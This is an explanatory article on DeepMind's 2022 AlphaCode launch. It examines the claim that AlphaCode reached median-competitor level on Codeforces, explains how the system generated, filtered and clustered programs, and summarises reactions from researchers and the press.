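# DeepMind's 2022 AlphaCode video and its claims about competitive programming

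## What was the AlphaCode video, and what did DeepMind claim in it?

AlphaCode is an artificial intelligence system that writes computer programs to solve contest problems. DeepMind, the British AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, introduced it on 2 February 2022. The launch consisted of a short promotional video, a blog post, a preprint (a research paper released before journal publication) and an interactive website. The main result was that AlphaCode had finished at about the level of the median human competitor in simulated entries to ten recent contests.

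No recording or transcript of the video was available, so its title, length, speakers and wording are unconfirmed, and the launch claims below come from the written materials. Class Central's *Competitive Programming with AlphaCode* (2022) lists a 57-minute research talk by David Choi, the project's technical lead, but that is a different recording.

The blog post, DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), presented the claims to the general public in about a thousand words. The preprint, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), described the method, the tests and some possible harms at length for researchers. The website let visitors browse visualisations of the model, explanations and selected samples, according to *AlphaCode data materials* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). A sample is one candidate program that AlphaCode generated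 for a problem. DeepMind also released CodeContests, the collection of contest problems and solutions it had used to train and test the system.

### How a programming contest works

Competitive programming means timed contests in which people write programs to solve newly set algorithmic problems. Formats vary, but typically a person or team gets 5 to 10 problems and about three hours to solve as many as possible. Each problem statement includes example tests, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs, and competitors can try their programs on these as often as they like. A server then runs each submitted program on hidden tests. The competitor learns whether the program passed all of them, though not always why it failed. Wrong submissions and slow solving both incur penalties, which discourages guessing.

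Li and colleagues print a typical problem, called Backspace, in full. It gives two strings of letters, s and t, and asks whether someone typing s from left to right could end up with t by pressing the Backspace key in place of some of the letters. Each press deletes the last remaining letter, if there is one. For example, if s is "ababa", the typist can produce "ba" by pressing Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters, but cannot produce "bb".

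The obvious method, trying every choice of letters to replace, is too slow. A string of n letters allows 2^n choices, or about 10^30 for 100 letters, and the strings in this problem can run to 100,000 letters with a time limit of two seconds. A faster method is to compare the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program crosses both off. If they differ, a Backspace must have replaced the last letter of s and removed a letter before it as well, so the program crosses two letters off s. If every letter of t is crossed off, the answer is yes. The check takes at most n steps. AlphaCode produced a correct program that uses this method, for a problem that Li and colleagues rate as medium difficulty.

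To solve such a problem, a programmer must read it carefully, find an algorithm fast enough to meet the limits, and write working code. Li and colleagues call the step from knowing what the problem is to knowing how to solve it "a great leap". Most of what was new in DeepMind's claims concerns this step, since earlier systems could already write code when told what the code should do.

Codeforces, where DeepMind ran its test, holds contests about every week and had more than 500,000 active users at the time. It gives each competitor a rating based on contest results, much like an Elo score in chess. The rating rises when a competitor places higher than the field's ratings predict and falls when they place lower. Competitors rated under 1200 are called "newbie", those from 1200 to 1399 "pupil", and, several ranks later, those at 3000 or above "legendary grandmaster". Problems also have difficulty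 ratings, and Backspace is rated 1500. Companies recruit from these contests and use similar problems in job interviews.

### What AI systems could program before AlphaCode

AlphaCode is built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text or code and can then generate more, one piece at a time. In early 2022, the best-known language model for programming was Codex, which OpenAI had announced the year before. OpenAI trained Codex on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an advanced autocomplete for programmers.

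Codex was good at short, well-specified jobs. It could often complete a Python function from its first line and a comment describing what the function should do. The tasks in HumanEval, OpenAI's test set for Codex, have a median description of 396 characters and a median solution of about 150. Li and colleagues report that the medians for the contest problems in CodeContests are 1,628 and 606 characters. They add that HumanEval descriptions tend to specify exactly what to implement, whereas competitors have to work that out for themselves in a contest problem.

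Li and colleagues put earlier solve rates on contest problems at around 1–5%. On the "competition" level of APPS, the hardest in that public benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, Codex solved 0.02% of problems with a single attempt. With 1,000 samples per problem and five submissions chosen from among them, it solved about 3%. Even these rates may be too high, because the APPS tests accept many incorrect programs. Li and colleagues checked by hand 50 passing APPS solutions from one of their own models and found that 60% were incorrect.

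They compare the 1–5% with AlphaCode's own best figure of 34.2%, but the two numbers come from different problem sets, so the ratio between them means little. Running AlphaCode on APPS itself gives a closer comparison. A small version, without several of the full system's components, solved 7.75% of the competition-level problems with five submissions chosen from 50,000 samples. That is more than double the Codex figure, but AlphaCode had fifty times as many samples to choose from.

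### The claims

DeepMind's central claim, in its blog post, was that AlphaCode "placed at about the level of the median competitor", with an estimated rank in the top 54% of participants. That rank means slightly more than half of the contestants did better. Li and colleagues note that contestants are a self-selected group, so matching the median contestant is harder than matching the average programmer. DeepMind chose contests newer than anything in AlphaCode's training data and, with Codeforces' permission, simulated taking part rather than entering the system live.

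DeepMind's blog post also describes the result as "the first time an AI code generation system has reached a competitive level" in programming competitions. Li and colleagues make the same claim twice, once without qualification and once with "to the best of our knowledge". Given the solve rates of earlier systems, there is little reason to doubt that AlphaCode was first. But neither text defines "competitive", which could mean able to place in the middle of the field or having a chance of winning, and AlphaCode was competitive only in the first, weaker sense.

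DeepMind's boldest claim was that AlphaCode had solved new problems that required critical thinking, logic, skill with algorithms and code, and an understanding of ordinary language. It argued that contest organisers write new problems each time, so a system cannot succeed by repeating solutions it has seen or by trying every algorithm that looks related. "Instead, our model must create novel and interesting solutions", DeepMind wrote in its post.

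That argument has two steps, and the first is stronger. All of AlphaCode's training data was older than the test problems, so it follows fairly directly that AlphaCode did not simply look up whole answers. The claim that it therefore exercised critical thinking is a further inference, from what a problem demands of people to how AlphaCode solved it. AlphaCode worked very differently from a person. It generated a huge number of programs for each problem and discarded nearly all of them, submitting at most ten. DeepMind was open about this in the post, and said that the automated process took the place of a competitor's trial and error.

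DeepMind said that work of this kind could make programmers more productive and open programming to people who do not write code, and it hoped that further research would "bring us closer to a problem-solving AI". In the preprint, Li and colleagues were more cautious about practical uses, writing that there were "few direct applications of this work outside of competitive programming" and that the wider uses would all need further work. They also discussed dangers that the blog post does not mention: better tools for people who write malware, unfair help in contests and job interviews, lower demand for programmers, and, in the longer term, systems that write and improve themselves.

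DeepMind acknowledged in its post that the result was "far from winning competitions", in the same sentence that called it "a substantial leap in AI problem-solving capabilities". 9to5Google quoted that sentence on launch day, so the caveat was not added later. DeepMind also wrote that the abilities needed "to excel at these competitions" were beyond existing AI systems, then described the progress it had made. That passage is easy to misread, but by DeepMind's own figures AlphaCode did not excel at them either.

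### The two endorsements

The blog post included comments from two well-known figures in competitive programming, and Silicon Republic's *AlphaCode* (2022) quoted both the day after the launch. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, said the results exceeded his expectations. He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require competitors to invent an algorithm, which he called the most difficult part. He said AlphaCode "managed to perform at the level of a promising new competitor".

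That phrase is much more modest than "competitive level", and it fits AlphaCode's estimated ratings better. On launch day Una_Shem, who told other Codeforces users the news, guessed that AlphaCode would be rated about 1300. Li and colleagues estimated 1238. Either rating would make AlphaCode a "pupil", the second-lowest title on the site.

Petr Mitrichev, a Google software engineer and world-class contest programmer, said he was "very impressed that AlphaCode could make progress in this area". He was excited to see how the model used its understanding of a problem statement to "guide its random exploration".

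Neither man was an author of the paper, but both had ties to the work. In their acknowledgements, Li and colleagues thank Mirzayanov for allowing them to evaluate AlphaCode on Codeforces, and Mitrichev for helping to connect them with Codeforces and for lending his expertise in competitive programming while they wrote the paper. Mitrichev also worked for DeepMind's sister company. He described a smaller role for himself in *A Berlekamp-Massey week*, a blog entry of 4 February 2022 that appears on the same page as Mitrichev (2022). He wrote that he had seen the submissions a couple of days before publication and "was not involved in any other way". Perhaps he did not count introductions and advice as involvement, but the acknowledgements are more specific than his account.

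Mitrichev's blog entry is more informative than his endorsement because in it he looked at the code. He chose one accepted submission as the best illustration of the state of the system. The first half of the program was meaningful, and he thought the model must have had a decent understanding of the problem statement to write it. The second half contained a loop he could not logically justify. The program still passed because, in the cases where the answer needed one more character at that point, either of two letters would do, so an arbitrary loop could supply it.

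From this he concluded that the model could turn instructions in a problem statement into code and could "sometimes make small logical steps" with the help of guided random exploration. He thought this was enough for the easy problems in Codeforces' lower divisions. He also wrote that AlphaCode had advanced the state of the art "by leaps and bounds", but that "we're still very far from actually solving problems with ML models". DeepMind itself had chosen to quote him, and his assessment is a useful correction to the language of critical thinking in the launch materials.

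### Publication in *Science*

*Science* published the paper on 8 December 2022 and put it on the cover. The abstract, reproduced in the forum post *DeepMind's AlphaCode is Competitive with Human Programmers in Coding Contests*, still gives an average ranking of top 54.3% and calls the tests "simulated evaluations". It also repeats the claim to be first, now for any "artificial intelligence system" and without the hedge. GeekWire's report on the journal version quoted a blunter statement of the limits, that "there's a massive gap between where we are now" and top programmers, with AlphaCode solving around 30% of problems in ten submissions.

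DeepMind revised its blog post on the same day. In a note at the top, the company gives the original date and says it made "minor updates to the text" to reflect publication in *Science*. The revised post therefore mixes the February announcement with additions from December, including the mention of the *Science* cover.

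## How did AlphaCode work, and do its results support the claim?

DeepMind trained AlphaCode to write programs like those people submit in contests, and built a separate process to pick the few worth submitting. This selection matters as much as the writing because almost all of the programs AlphaCode wrote were wrong.

### Training

Li and colleagues first trained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of public code in 12 programming languages, which they copied from GitHub on 14 July 2021. AlphaCode's language model consists of an encoder, which reads one text, and a decoder, which writes another, one token (a short piece of text or code) at a time. In this first stage, called pre-training, the researchers cut each file at a random point, fed the first part to the encoder and trained the decoder to predict the rest. They built models of five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters (the numbers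 that training adjusts). They stopped training the largest model early because their computing resources were limited, so its results may understate what a model of that size could do.

Pre-training made the models fluent but left them able to solve very few contest problems. DeepMind then fine-tuned them, or trained them further on narrower material, using CodeContests. Its training portion has 13,328 problems with an average of about 920 human submissions each, nearly two-thirds of them wrong. The wrong submissions were still useful because a header above each problem statement marked whether the submission was correct. The header also listed the problem's difficulty rating, topic tags and programming language. When AlphaCode later attempted new problems, the header always specified a correct solution.

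Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every solution in its training data, but AlphaCode needed only one correct solution to each problem. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the training signal for each token by the square root of the probability the model already gave it, or by 0.05 if that was larger. This concentrated training on approaches to which the model already gave high probability.

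Both training stages mattered. With 100,000 samples per problem, a one-billion-parameter model trained on GitHub code and then on CodeContests solved 21.5% of problems, compared with 10.5% for one trained on CodeContests alone.

### From a million programs to ten

For a new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million samples, half in Python and half in C++. It varied them by putting random tags and a random difficulty rating in the header each time. It did not use the real ones because competitors cannot see them during a contest. *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, a post on James Shore's website, reproduces a header for the Backspace problem that gives a rating of 1200 instead of the real 1500.

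Random tags worked about as well as the true ones when each sample got a new random set. In a test with the one-billion-parameter model and 1,024 samples per problem, they gave a solve rate of 13.5%, compared with 13.3% for the true tags. Using one random set for all of a problem's samples gave 11.9%.

A tag can change which algorithm the model writes. In one problem, the program is given a prime number P, at least 5, and must find two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. It can search for such a pair or simply print 2 and P − 1, which both leave a remainder of 1. The model wrote 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force".

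AlphaCode then filtered the samples by running each one on the problem's example tests and discarding those that failed. On average, 0.73% of the 41-billion-parameter model's samples passed, so a million samples would leave about 7,300. For about 8% of problems, however, not one sample in a million passed. A program that passed could still be wrong. In the discussion under Una_Shem's post, a Codeforces user described a submission to a hard problem that had the answers to small cases written into it and did "something random" for everything else.

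AlphaCode still had thousands of programs and could submit only ten, so it used clustering to choose among them. Li and colleagues had trained a second model to generate test inputs from a problem statement. AlphaCode ran up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 of these inputs. In the average case, it would run all 7,300, for a total of 365,000 runs. Programs that produced the same outputs formed a cluster. AlphaCode then submitted one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on.

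The method did not require knowing the right outputs for the invented inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that it worked because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to agree and so form large clusters. They also found that it solved far fewer problems than perfect selection from the same samples would have.

### Backspace, worked by hand

AlphaCode's program for Backspace works back from the ends of the two strings, removing a matching pair of letters or else two letters from s. With s = "ababa", the steps for "ba" and "bb" are:

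| Target t | Left of s | Left of t | Last letters | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba | ababa | ba | a and a | remove both |
| ba | abab | b | b and b | remove both |
| ba | aba | nothing | | answer yes |
| bb | ababa | bb | a and b | remove two from s |
| bb | aba | bb | a and b | remove two from s |
| bb | a | bb | a and b | remove the only letter of s |
| bb | nothing | bb | | answer no |

In the first case "aba" is left over, but the typist can press Backspace in place of each of these three letters, which does nothing because the line is still empty, and then type "ba".

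AlphaCode's Python program stores each string as a list and reverses both lists so that the last letters come first. It then compares and removes letters until one list is empty. If nothing is left of t, it prints "YES". It also copies each matched letter into a third list that it never uses.

Codeforces users thought the program might be too slow with 100,000 letters, because each time it removes a letter from the front of a list, Python has to move all the others up. One user resubmitted the program to check, and it finished within the time limit.

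### What more samples buy

Li and colleagues measured how the solve rate changed with the number of samples, using 117 problems published after the training data ended. Only the results in the last column use clustering.

| Samples per problem | 1 billion parameters | 9 billion | 41 billion | 41 billion with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
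| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With clustering, each tenfold increase in samples added a little over 4 percentage points on average, though the last one added only 2.4. Even at the average rate, solving half of the problems would take about 4 billion samples per problem. Better models gained more from the same increase. Between a thousand and a million samples, the solve rate without clustering rose by 11.8 points for the smallest model in the table, 13.2 for the middle one and 14.9 for the largest. Improving the model could therefore reduce the number of samples needed.

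These solve rates are probably too high, because CodeContests accepts many programs that are too slow. To make its tests stricter, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs and kept the new ones for which 30 correct human programs gave the same output. They then checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems. Only 4% were wrong, compared with 62% before they added tests and removed poorly tested problems, but 46% were wrong or too slow.

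A Codeforces user ran a rougher check by submitting seven programs that DeepMind's website marked as correct, and Codeforces accepted one. The sample is small, but it also suggests that some programs marked as correct were wrong. The contest placings do not have this problem, because Codeforces itself judged the contest programs.

### The ten contests

DeepMind's main claim, that AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median competitor, is based on ten Codeforces contests. These were all the contests with more than 5,000 participants between 1 and 28 December 2021, so DeepMind did not pick favourable ones. AlphaCode combined samples from its 41-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. Li and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and averaged the results. Each figure below is the percentage of contestants who did better than AlphaCode, so lower is better.

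| Codeforces contest | No time penalty | Estimate | Maximum time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1591 | 43.5% | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| 1608 | 43.6% | 46.3% | 95.7% |
| 1613 | 59.8% | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| 1615 | 60.5% | 62.4% | 90.4% |
| 1617 | 65.1% | 73.9% | 82.3% |
| 1618 | 32.2% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| 1619 | 47.1% | 47.3% | 88.1% |
| 1620 | 54.0% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| 1622 | 57.5% | 66.2% | 81.6% |
| 1623 | 20.6% | 20.9% | 55.3% |
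| Average | 48.4% | 54.3% | 77.2% |

AlphaCode beat the median in four contests and fell short of it in six. Without its best contest, the average would have been 58.0%.

A competitor can finish mid-field on Codeforces by solving only a few problems. With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved 15 to 18 problems in each run through the ten contests, an average of fewer than two per contest. Most were among the easiest. In contest 1608, it finished ahead of more than half the field by solving one problem, which had the lowest difficulty rating Codeforces gives.

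When so many people solve the same one or two problems, speed largely decides their order. AlphaCode's speed depended on its hardware, and Li and colleagues simulated a run on 7,500 of Google's specialised AI chips throughout each contest. AlphaCode made its first submission for a problem after 12 minutes at the latest, five more after an hour, and the rest after 108 minutes, with two minutes added each time for clustering. The outer columns of the table show the results under other assumptions. In contest 1608, the same single solution could have put AlphaCode anywhere from 43.6% to 95.7%. "About the median" fairly describes the estimate, but the estimate assumes an enormous amount of computing power.

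Wrong submissions also affected AlphaCode's ranking. In all three runs of contest 1615, it solved only the easiest problem. In two runs, it got the problem right on the first try, within three minutes, and placed at 47.2% and 48.9%. In the other, it made four wrong submissions first, took ten minutes, and placed at 91.2%.

Across all ten contests, the three runs averaged 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. Li and colleagues used the same samples each time, in a new order and with new inputs for clustering. Fresh samples or a retrained model could have made the results vary more.

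Li and colleagues also report an average placing of 48.8% with no limit on submissions. They measured this only in the second and third runs, which averaged about 51.4% with the limit, so removing it gained about 2.5 points. The gain appears to be 5.5 points if 48.8% is compared with the average of all three runs, because that average includes the first run, which was the worst. Without the limit, AlphaCode averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4. It made 91 wrong submissions before solving the hardest problem it solved, which was rated 1800.

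### Simulated participation

DeepMind wrote in its blog post that it had evaluated AlphaCode by "simulating participation", but also that AlphaCode had ranked in the top 54% "in real-world programming competitions". The contests, human contestants and judging system were real, but the researchers submitted AlphaCode's programs after the contests had ended and worked out where it would have placed. They acknowledge that a live contest is an unbiased test, but say that it adds a lot of complexity and is not a stable benchmark. Simulation also let them repeat each contest.

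AlphaCode had one advantage over live competitors. Some problems have several correct outputs, such as the one about remainders, where any suitable pair of numbers will do. AlphaCode's filtering compared each sample's output with a single expected output, so it could discard a correct program that gave a different answer. To make this less likely, Li and colleagues replaced the printed example output with the most common one from human solutions, which a live competitor could not have seen.

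They call the advantage slight, but it affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run. AlphaCode might have solved some of those anyway. Still, it solved so few problems per contest that losing even a couple could have noticeably worsened its average.

### Why a rating of 1238 ranks so high

AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The 54.3% figure compares it with the entrants in a contest instead. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger competitors enter more often. That would make the typical field stronger than the list of recent users, because someone who enters every week appears in the field repeatedly but counts only once among recent users.

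How Codeforces displays ratings may also have contributed. MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, had announced that new accounts would show a rating of 0 and catch up with their true rating over six contests. A newcomer with a true rating of 1400 would show about 500 after one contest. If the top 28% figure uses displayed ratings, which Li and colleagues do not specify, it counts many newcomers as weaker than they are. The contest placings better show how AlphaCode compared with the people it would have faced.

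### Did AlphaCode copy, and did it use the problem statement?

Li and colleagues checked that the split by date ruled out copying whole solutions. They tried one solution from each training problem on all 117 later problems, and none worked. When they split the problems at random instead, the same method solved 4.1%.

AlphaCode could still have copied large parts of old programs. To check, the researchers looked for the longest stretch of text that each of 100 correct AlphaCode programs shared with the training data, and did the same for human programs, with similar results. The shared text was mostly routine code for reading input. The researchers also examined 50 AlphaCode programs more closely and found no copied core logic. This fits Codeforces users' observation that some programs contained people's personal templates, including functions the program never used.

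The researchers also tested how the one-billion-parameter model responded to changes in the wording of problems. One problem asked for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list, and 17.1% of samples solved it. Explaining the task at greater length raised the rate slightly, to 19.4%. When the researchers changed "maximum" to "minimum", only 0.1% of samples still solved the original problem. The model was clearly using the problem statement and not just trying every program that suited the general topic.

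The same tests also show how much AlphaCode struggled to find the idea behind a solution. In a problem called Mocha and Math, the goal is to make the largest number in a list as small as possible by repeatedly combining numbers with bitwise AND, an operation that never makes a number larger. The solution is to combine every number with every other. When Li and colleagues replaced the problem's story with a one-sentence instruction to do that, the share of correct samples rose from 12% to 55%.

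A Codeforces user found that one of AlphaCode's programs for this problem had missed the shortcut. It combined the numbers in every stretch of the list and chose the smallest result, although combining the whole list always gives the smallest result. The answer was right, and with at most 100 numbers the extra work did not matter. But the program is weak support for DeepMind's talk of critical thinking.

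### An independent comparison with human programs

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022), Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues compared 44 AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human ones for the same 22 problems. They took the AlphaCode programs from DeepMind's website, choosing only ones marked correct. To measure similarity, they split each program into overlapping runs of three tokens and calculated what share of the runs two programs had in common. On average, each AlphaCode program's closest human match scored 0.56 out of 1 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four AlphaCode programs were identical to human ones, all for problems with the lowest difficulty rating.

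Lertbanjongngam and colleagues conclude that AlphaCode probably does not copy whole programs but mixes pieces of many human ones. Their evidence for mixing is weak because it relies on matching runs of three tokens, roughly the length of "x = 1". Almost any short program will share most of its runs with one of hundreds of others that solve the same problem. They also do not report how similar the human programs were to each other. People wrote these solutions after AlphaCode's training data ended, so AlphaCode could not have copied even an identical one.

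Their speed tests are more informative. They ran each AlphaCode program on very large inputs and compared it with the most similar human program. Of the 22 problems, the human program was significantly faster on 11 in C++ and 6 in Python. AlphaCode's was faster on three in each language, by a few hundredths of a second at most. At least 13 of the 44 AlphaCode programs exceeded the five-second limit, and one used more than 8,000 megabytes of memory while the human program used 1.5.

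One of the programs that ran out of time was for a problem rated 2900, far above anything AlphaCode solved in the contests. DeepMind's website marked the program as correct, but a Codeforces user had already pointed out that it tried every possibility and could not pass.

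## How did programmers and researchers react in 2022?

The reactions on record are to AlphaCode, not to DeepMind's launch video. Una_Shem sent Codeforces users to the blog post, the longest essays by researchers were about the paper, and the press reports described below do not discuss the video. Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, published a separate video, an interview titled *AlphaCode - with the authors!*, on 2 March 2022. A listing shows 11,830 views for the interview, and about four of its 54 minutes are on how the media received AlphaCode.

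### The "average programmer"

On launch day, The Verge reported in a headline that DeepMind considered AlphaCode "as good as an average human programmer". Slashdot's *DeepMind Says Its New AI Coding Engine ...* (2022), a technology forum page, reproduces the headline and the start of the article. The Verge placed AlphaCode in the top 54 percent of "human coders", although DeepMind had compared it only with people who entered the contests. The Verge also wrote that AlphaCode's skills were not necessarily representative of an average coder's work.

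Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that month in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (Davis, 2022). He called the headline inevitable but pointed out that "DeepMind made no such claim". He was right, since the blog post referred to the median competitor.

Other writers made the same mistake. Kahn (2022), in *Learning to code will not save your kids*, wrote in Fortune that AlphaCode could complete new tasks "as well as an average human coder". In December, Parisi (2022), in *Deepmind's AlphaCode AI Can Program Like Human Coders*, wrote that it solved coding challenges as well as "the average person", though the average person cannot program. A photo caption in Tech Monitor said AlphaCode beat 54% of the entrants, when it had actually ranked within the top 54%. VentureBeat reported that DeepMind had run the system live, but the researchers had simulated its entries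 afterwards.

The median contestant is the one who finishes in the middle of a contest's rankings. Many contestants practise, so an experienced programmer who has never trained for contests might finish well below the middle. The headline may therefore even have understated AlphaCode's ability on contest problems. But an average programmer spends most of the working day on other tasks, and DeepMind had not tested AlphaCode on those. Parisi also quotes a more useful comparison from *Science*, which likened AlphaCode's contest performance to that of "a novice programmer with a few months to a year of training".

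### Contest problems and paid work

Many working programmers replied that the hard part of their job is finding out what to write. One Slashdot user described building an email system for a commercial estate agent who asked for a "tickler" feature. The programmer needed at least an hour of conversation to learn that the client wanted reminder emails that would arrive on a later date. After that, the way to build it was obvious. In a programming contest, the organisers define the task before anyone starts.

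James Shore made a similar argument in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, replying to people on the forum Hacker News who feared for their careers. He thought the core of programming was analysing what people want and expressing a solution clearly, in a form that is easy to change later. Algorithms and mathematics, which AlphaCode could do, were "a very small part of this work". He accepted that AlphaCode's successors might do real programming, but suspected that someone would always have to define the problem for them.

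Some Slashdot users went further and argued that a specification detailed enough for an AI to work from is already a program, and that the AI is just a compiler (software that translates a program into instructions a machine can run). This is too strong, at least for contest problems. The statement of the Backspace problem defines which answers are correct but gives no method for finding them within two seconds, and a compiler needs someone to supply that method.

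Researchers who spoke to the press mostly agreed with Shore. Peter Schrammel, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex and co-founder of a software company, told Tech Monitor that developers' main challenge was "extracting the requirements from the stakeholders' heads". He added that compilers had automated a lot of tedious work without reducing the number of developers. Dzmitry Bahdanau, a research scientist at the software company ServiceNow, told the same magazine that AI coding at a skilled human's level was "still light-years away". Gary Marcus of New York University compared AlphaCode to an accountant's calculator and thought a replacement for human programmers was decades away, according to Techsvet.cz's *Stroje se zlepšují v psaní vlastního kódu*, a Czech summary of a CNBC story.

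Kahn drew the opposite conclusion, that systems like AlphaCode would begin to end the need for "vast armies of human coders". He argued that, once trained, AlphaCode could probably write a program for less than a team of people would charge, and that later versions would be better and cheaper. The cost comparison is shaky because Kahn thought AlphaCode generated several hundred candidate programs per problem, when it generated up to a million, and because a team does much more than write contest programs. His expectation that later versions would improve did not depend on either point.

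Another worry was reliability. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that readers may forgive a wrong word in an AI-written story, but one program error missed in testing could "bring down space shuttles and destroy economies". Matthew Hutson, who covers AI for *Science*, quoted the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama, who suggested that organisations treat the AI like any other programmer and never let one programmer be able to bring the whole organisation down.

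By the time *Science* published the paper in December, people were comparing AlphaCode with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the week before. Sam Skjonsberg, an engineer at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told GeekWire that ChatGPT's code often had small bugs but was readable and easy to modify. He noted that contest results don't measure whether people can understand the code. This limitation matters a lot if Shore is right about what programming is.

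### The Codeforces thread

In an announcement on Codeforces that received more than 3,000 net upvotes, Una_Shem guessed a rating near 1300. The top comment was "AI is such a noob", and someone answered, "At least its better than me". Another user complained that the bot was breaking the site's rules by having more than one account. Someone else proposed printing all future problems in a font that machines could not read, but other people could not read it either.

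Users also had a serious discussion about cheating. One pointed out that the rules allowed code from any tool published before the contest began, so using AlphaCode would be legal if DeepMind released it. DeepMind had released only the training problems and solutions, so the loophole was not yet much use. Some users wanted a new rule against AI help. Another suggested copying the chess site Lichess, which labels its bots, and letting AI systems compete without affecting anyone else's rating. He expected bots to make contests more popular, as he thought they had done for chess.

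Others were afraid for their jobs. One wrote that AI could hit developers very hard, then wondered whether they were afraid because they were a "grey programmer" (Codeforces shows its lowest-rated users' names in grey). Someone replied that programmers would move on to building AI, and another person answered, "Unless there is AI capable of developing AI to solve problems."

One user wanted AlphaCode banned and said they did not consent to helping develop it. The comment received 99 net downvotes, and others mocked it by pasting it again underneath. The point about consent deserved a better reception, because DeepMind had trained AlphaCode on millions of programs written by contestants, many of whom used the site where the comment appeared.

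### Aaronson's talking dog

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, spent an evening working through the paper's example problems. He called the system "absolutely astounding" in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*.

His main example was a problem about singers. Once a competitor strips away the story, what remains is a set of equations, and the task is to find positive whole numbers that satisfy them, or to report that none exist. With four unknowns and some made-up totals, the equations look like this:

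| Left side | Total |
|---|---|
| w + 2x + 3y + 4z | 20 |
| 4w + x + 2y + 3z | 17 |
| 3w + 4x + y + 2z | 18 |
| 2w + 3x + 4y + z | 15 |

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving equations, takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Aaronson left the faster method as an exercise, and subtracting neighbouring equations works. Adding all four equations gives 10(w + x + y + z) = 70, so the unknowns add up to 7. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x + y + z − 3w = 3, or 7 − 4w = 3, so w is 1. Doing the same for the other pairs gives x = 2, y = 1 and z = 3. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, and AlphaCode's program was equally fast.

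Aaronson conceded most of the critics' points about the discarded candidates, the amount of training and the modest solve rate. He also granted that AlphaCode worked only when given a complete description and example tests. But he was comparing it with the AI of his student days, 20 to 25 years earlier. He likened the critics to people who hear a dog hold meaningful conversations in English and complain that it is not a very eloquent speaker.

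The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested in the comments that AlphaCode was like an eloquent dog, with better grammar than most humans but little more ability than other dogs to reason over long stretches. Another commenter objected that AlphaCode could not come up with its own examples, so people still had to supply the judgement. Aaronson replied that reducing programming to writing an English description and some examples would itself be a huge change. He agreed that finding out what a customer wants would be harder for AI.

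### Davis's objections

Davis, too, found AlphaCode astonishing. He wrote that its programs were often 20 lines long and "intricate, clever, and by no means cookie-cutter". But he also saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in the method, because the model, though remarkably well trained, still needed a lot of attempts.

With so many candidates, AlphaCode depended completely on the example tests to reject the bad ones. Davis thought that people could usually solve problems without examples, with a little more work, whereas AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. He did not explain how he reached that figure, but it is close to what the filtering results imply, since only about one sample in 137 passed the example tests. The figure probably applies more to the chance that a single submission is correct than to the share of problems solved, because ten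 unfiltered attempts would still solve some of the easiest problems.

In March, Davis added a concern about the input format. In every problem he had looked at, the first line of input gave the number of test cases and the cases followed in order. Backspace has this format. He argued that if AlphaCode had only seen inputs arranged this way, a different arrangement might break it, and that only an experiment could settle the matter. DeepMind's own experiments with reworded problems changed the description or the task, so they do not test this.

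Davis also noted that people had hand-coded the filtering and selection of programs, with "little or no machine learning involved". He thought this mattered to debates about whether machine learning alone can produce AI, though he did not count it against AlphaCode. J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, seemed to say the opposite in a commentary that *Science* published with the paper. GeekWire quoted him as saying that the most surprising thing was that AlphaCode had "no explicit built-in knowledge about the structure of computer code" and learned it all from examples.

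The two accounts are compatible because Kolter's remark fits the language model that writes the programs, while Davis's fits the process that selects among them. Davis slightly understated the role of learning in that process, since a second trained model generates the inputs used for clustering. Kolter invited researchers to try "hybrid" methods that combine learning with engineered knowledge, though AlphaCode was arguably already such a method.

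### From 20 lines to 200

Davis objected that the number of samples AlphaCode needed could reasonably be expected to grow exponentially with the length of the program. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems with programs of about 20 lines. Davis wrote that a program of 200 lines, a standard assignment for second-year students, "might well require" 10^60 samples.

The calculation assumes that every line has the same chance of being right, however long the program is. If that chance is one half, a 20-line program is right about once in 2^20 attempts, or roughly a million. Each further line doubles the number of attempts, so a 200-line program needs about 2^200, or roughly 10^60. A colleague of Aaronson's had a similar thought, and Aaronson compared AlphaCode to an early quantum computer, whose errors build up with each instruction until it must repeat a long calculation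 an impossible number of times.

Davis said that only a test could confirm the exponential growth, and his starting figure is also doubtful. A million was the number of samples DeepMind allowed, not the number a typical solved problem needed. With a thousand samples, the same model solved 21% of problems, about three-fifths as many as with a million. Starting from a thousand gives 10^30 samples for 200 lines instead of 10^60, which is still hopeless.

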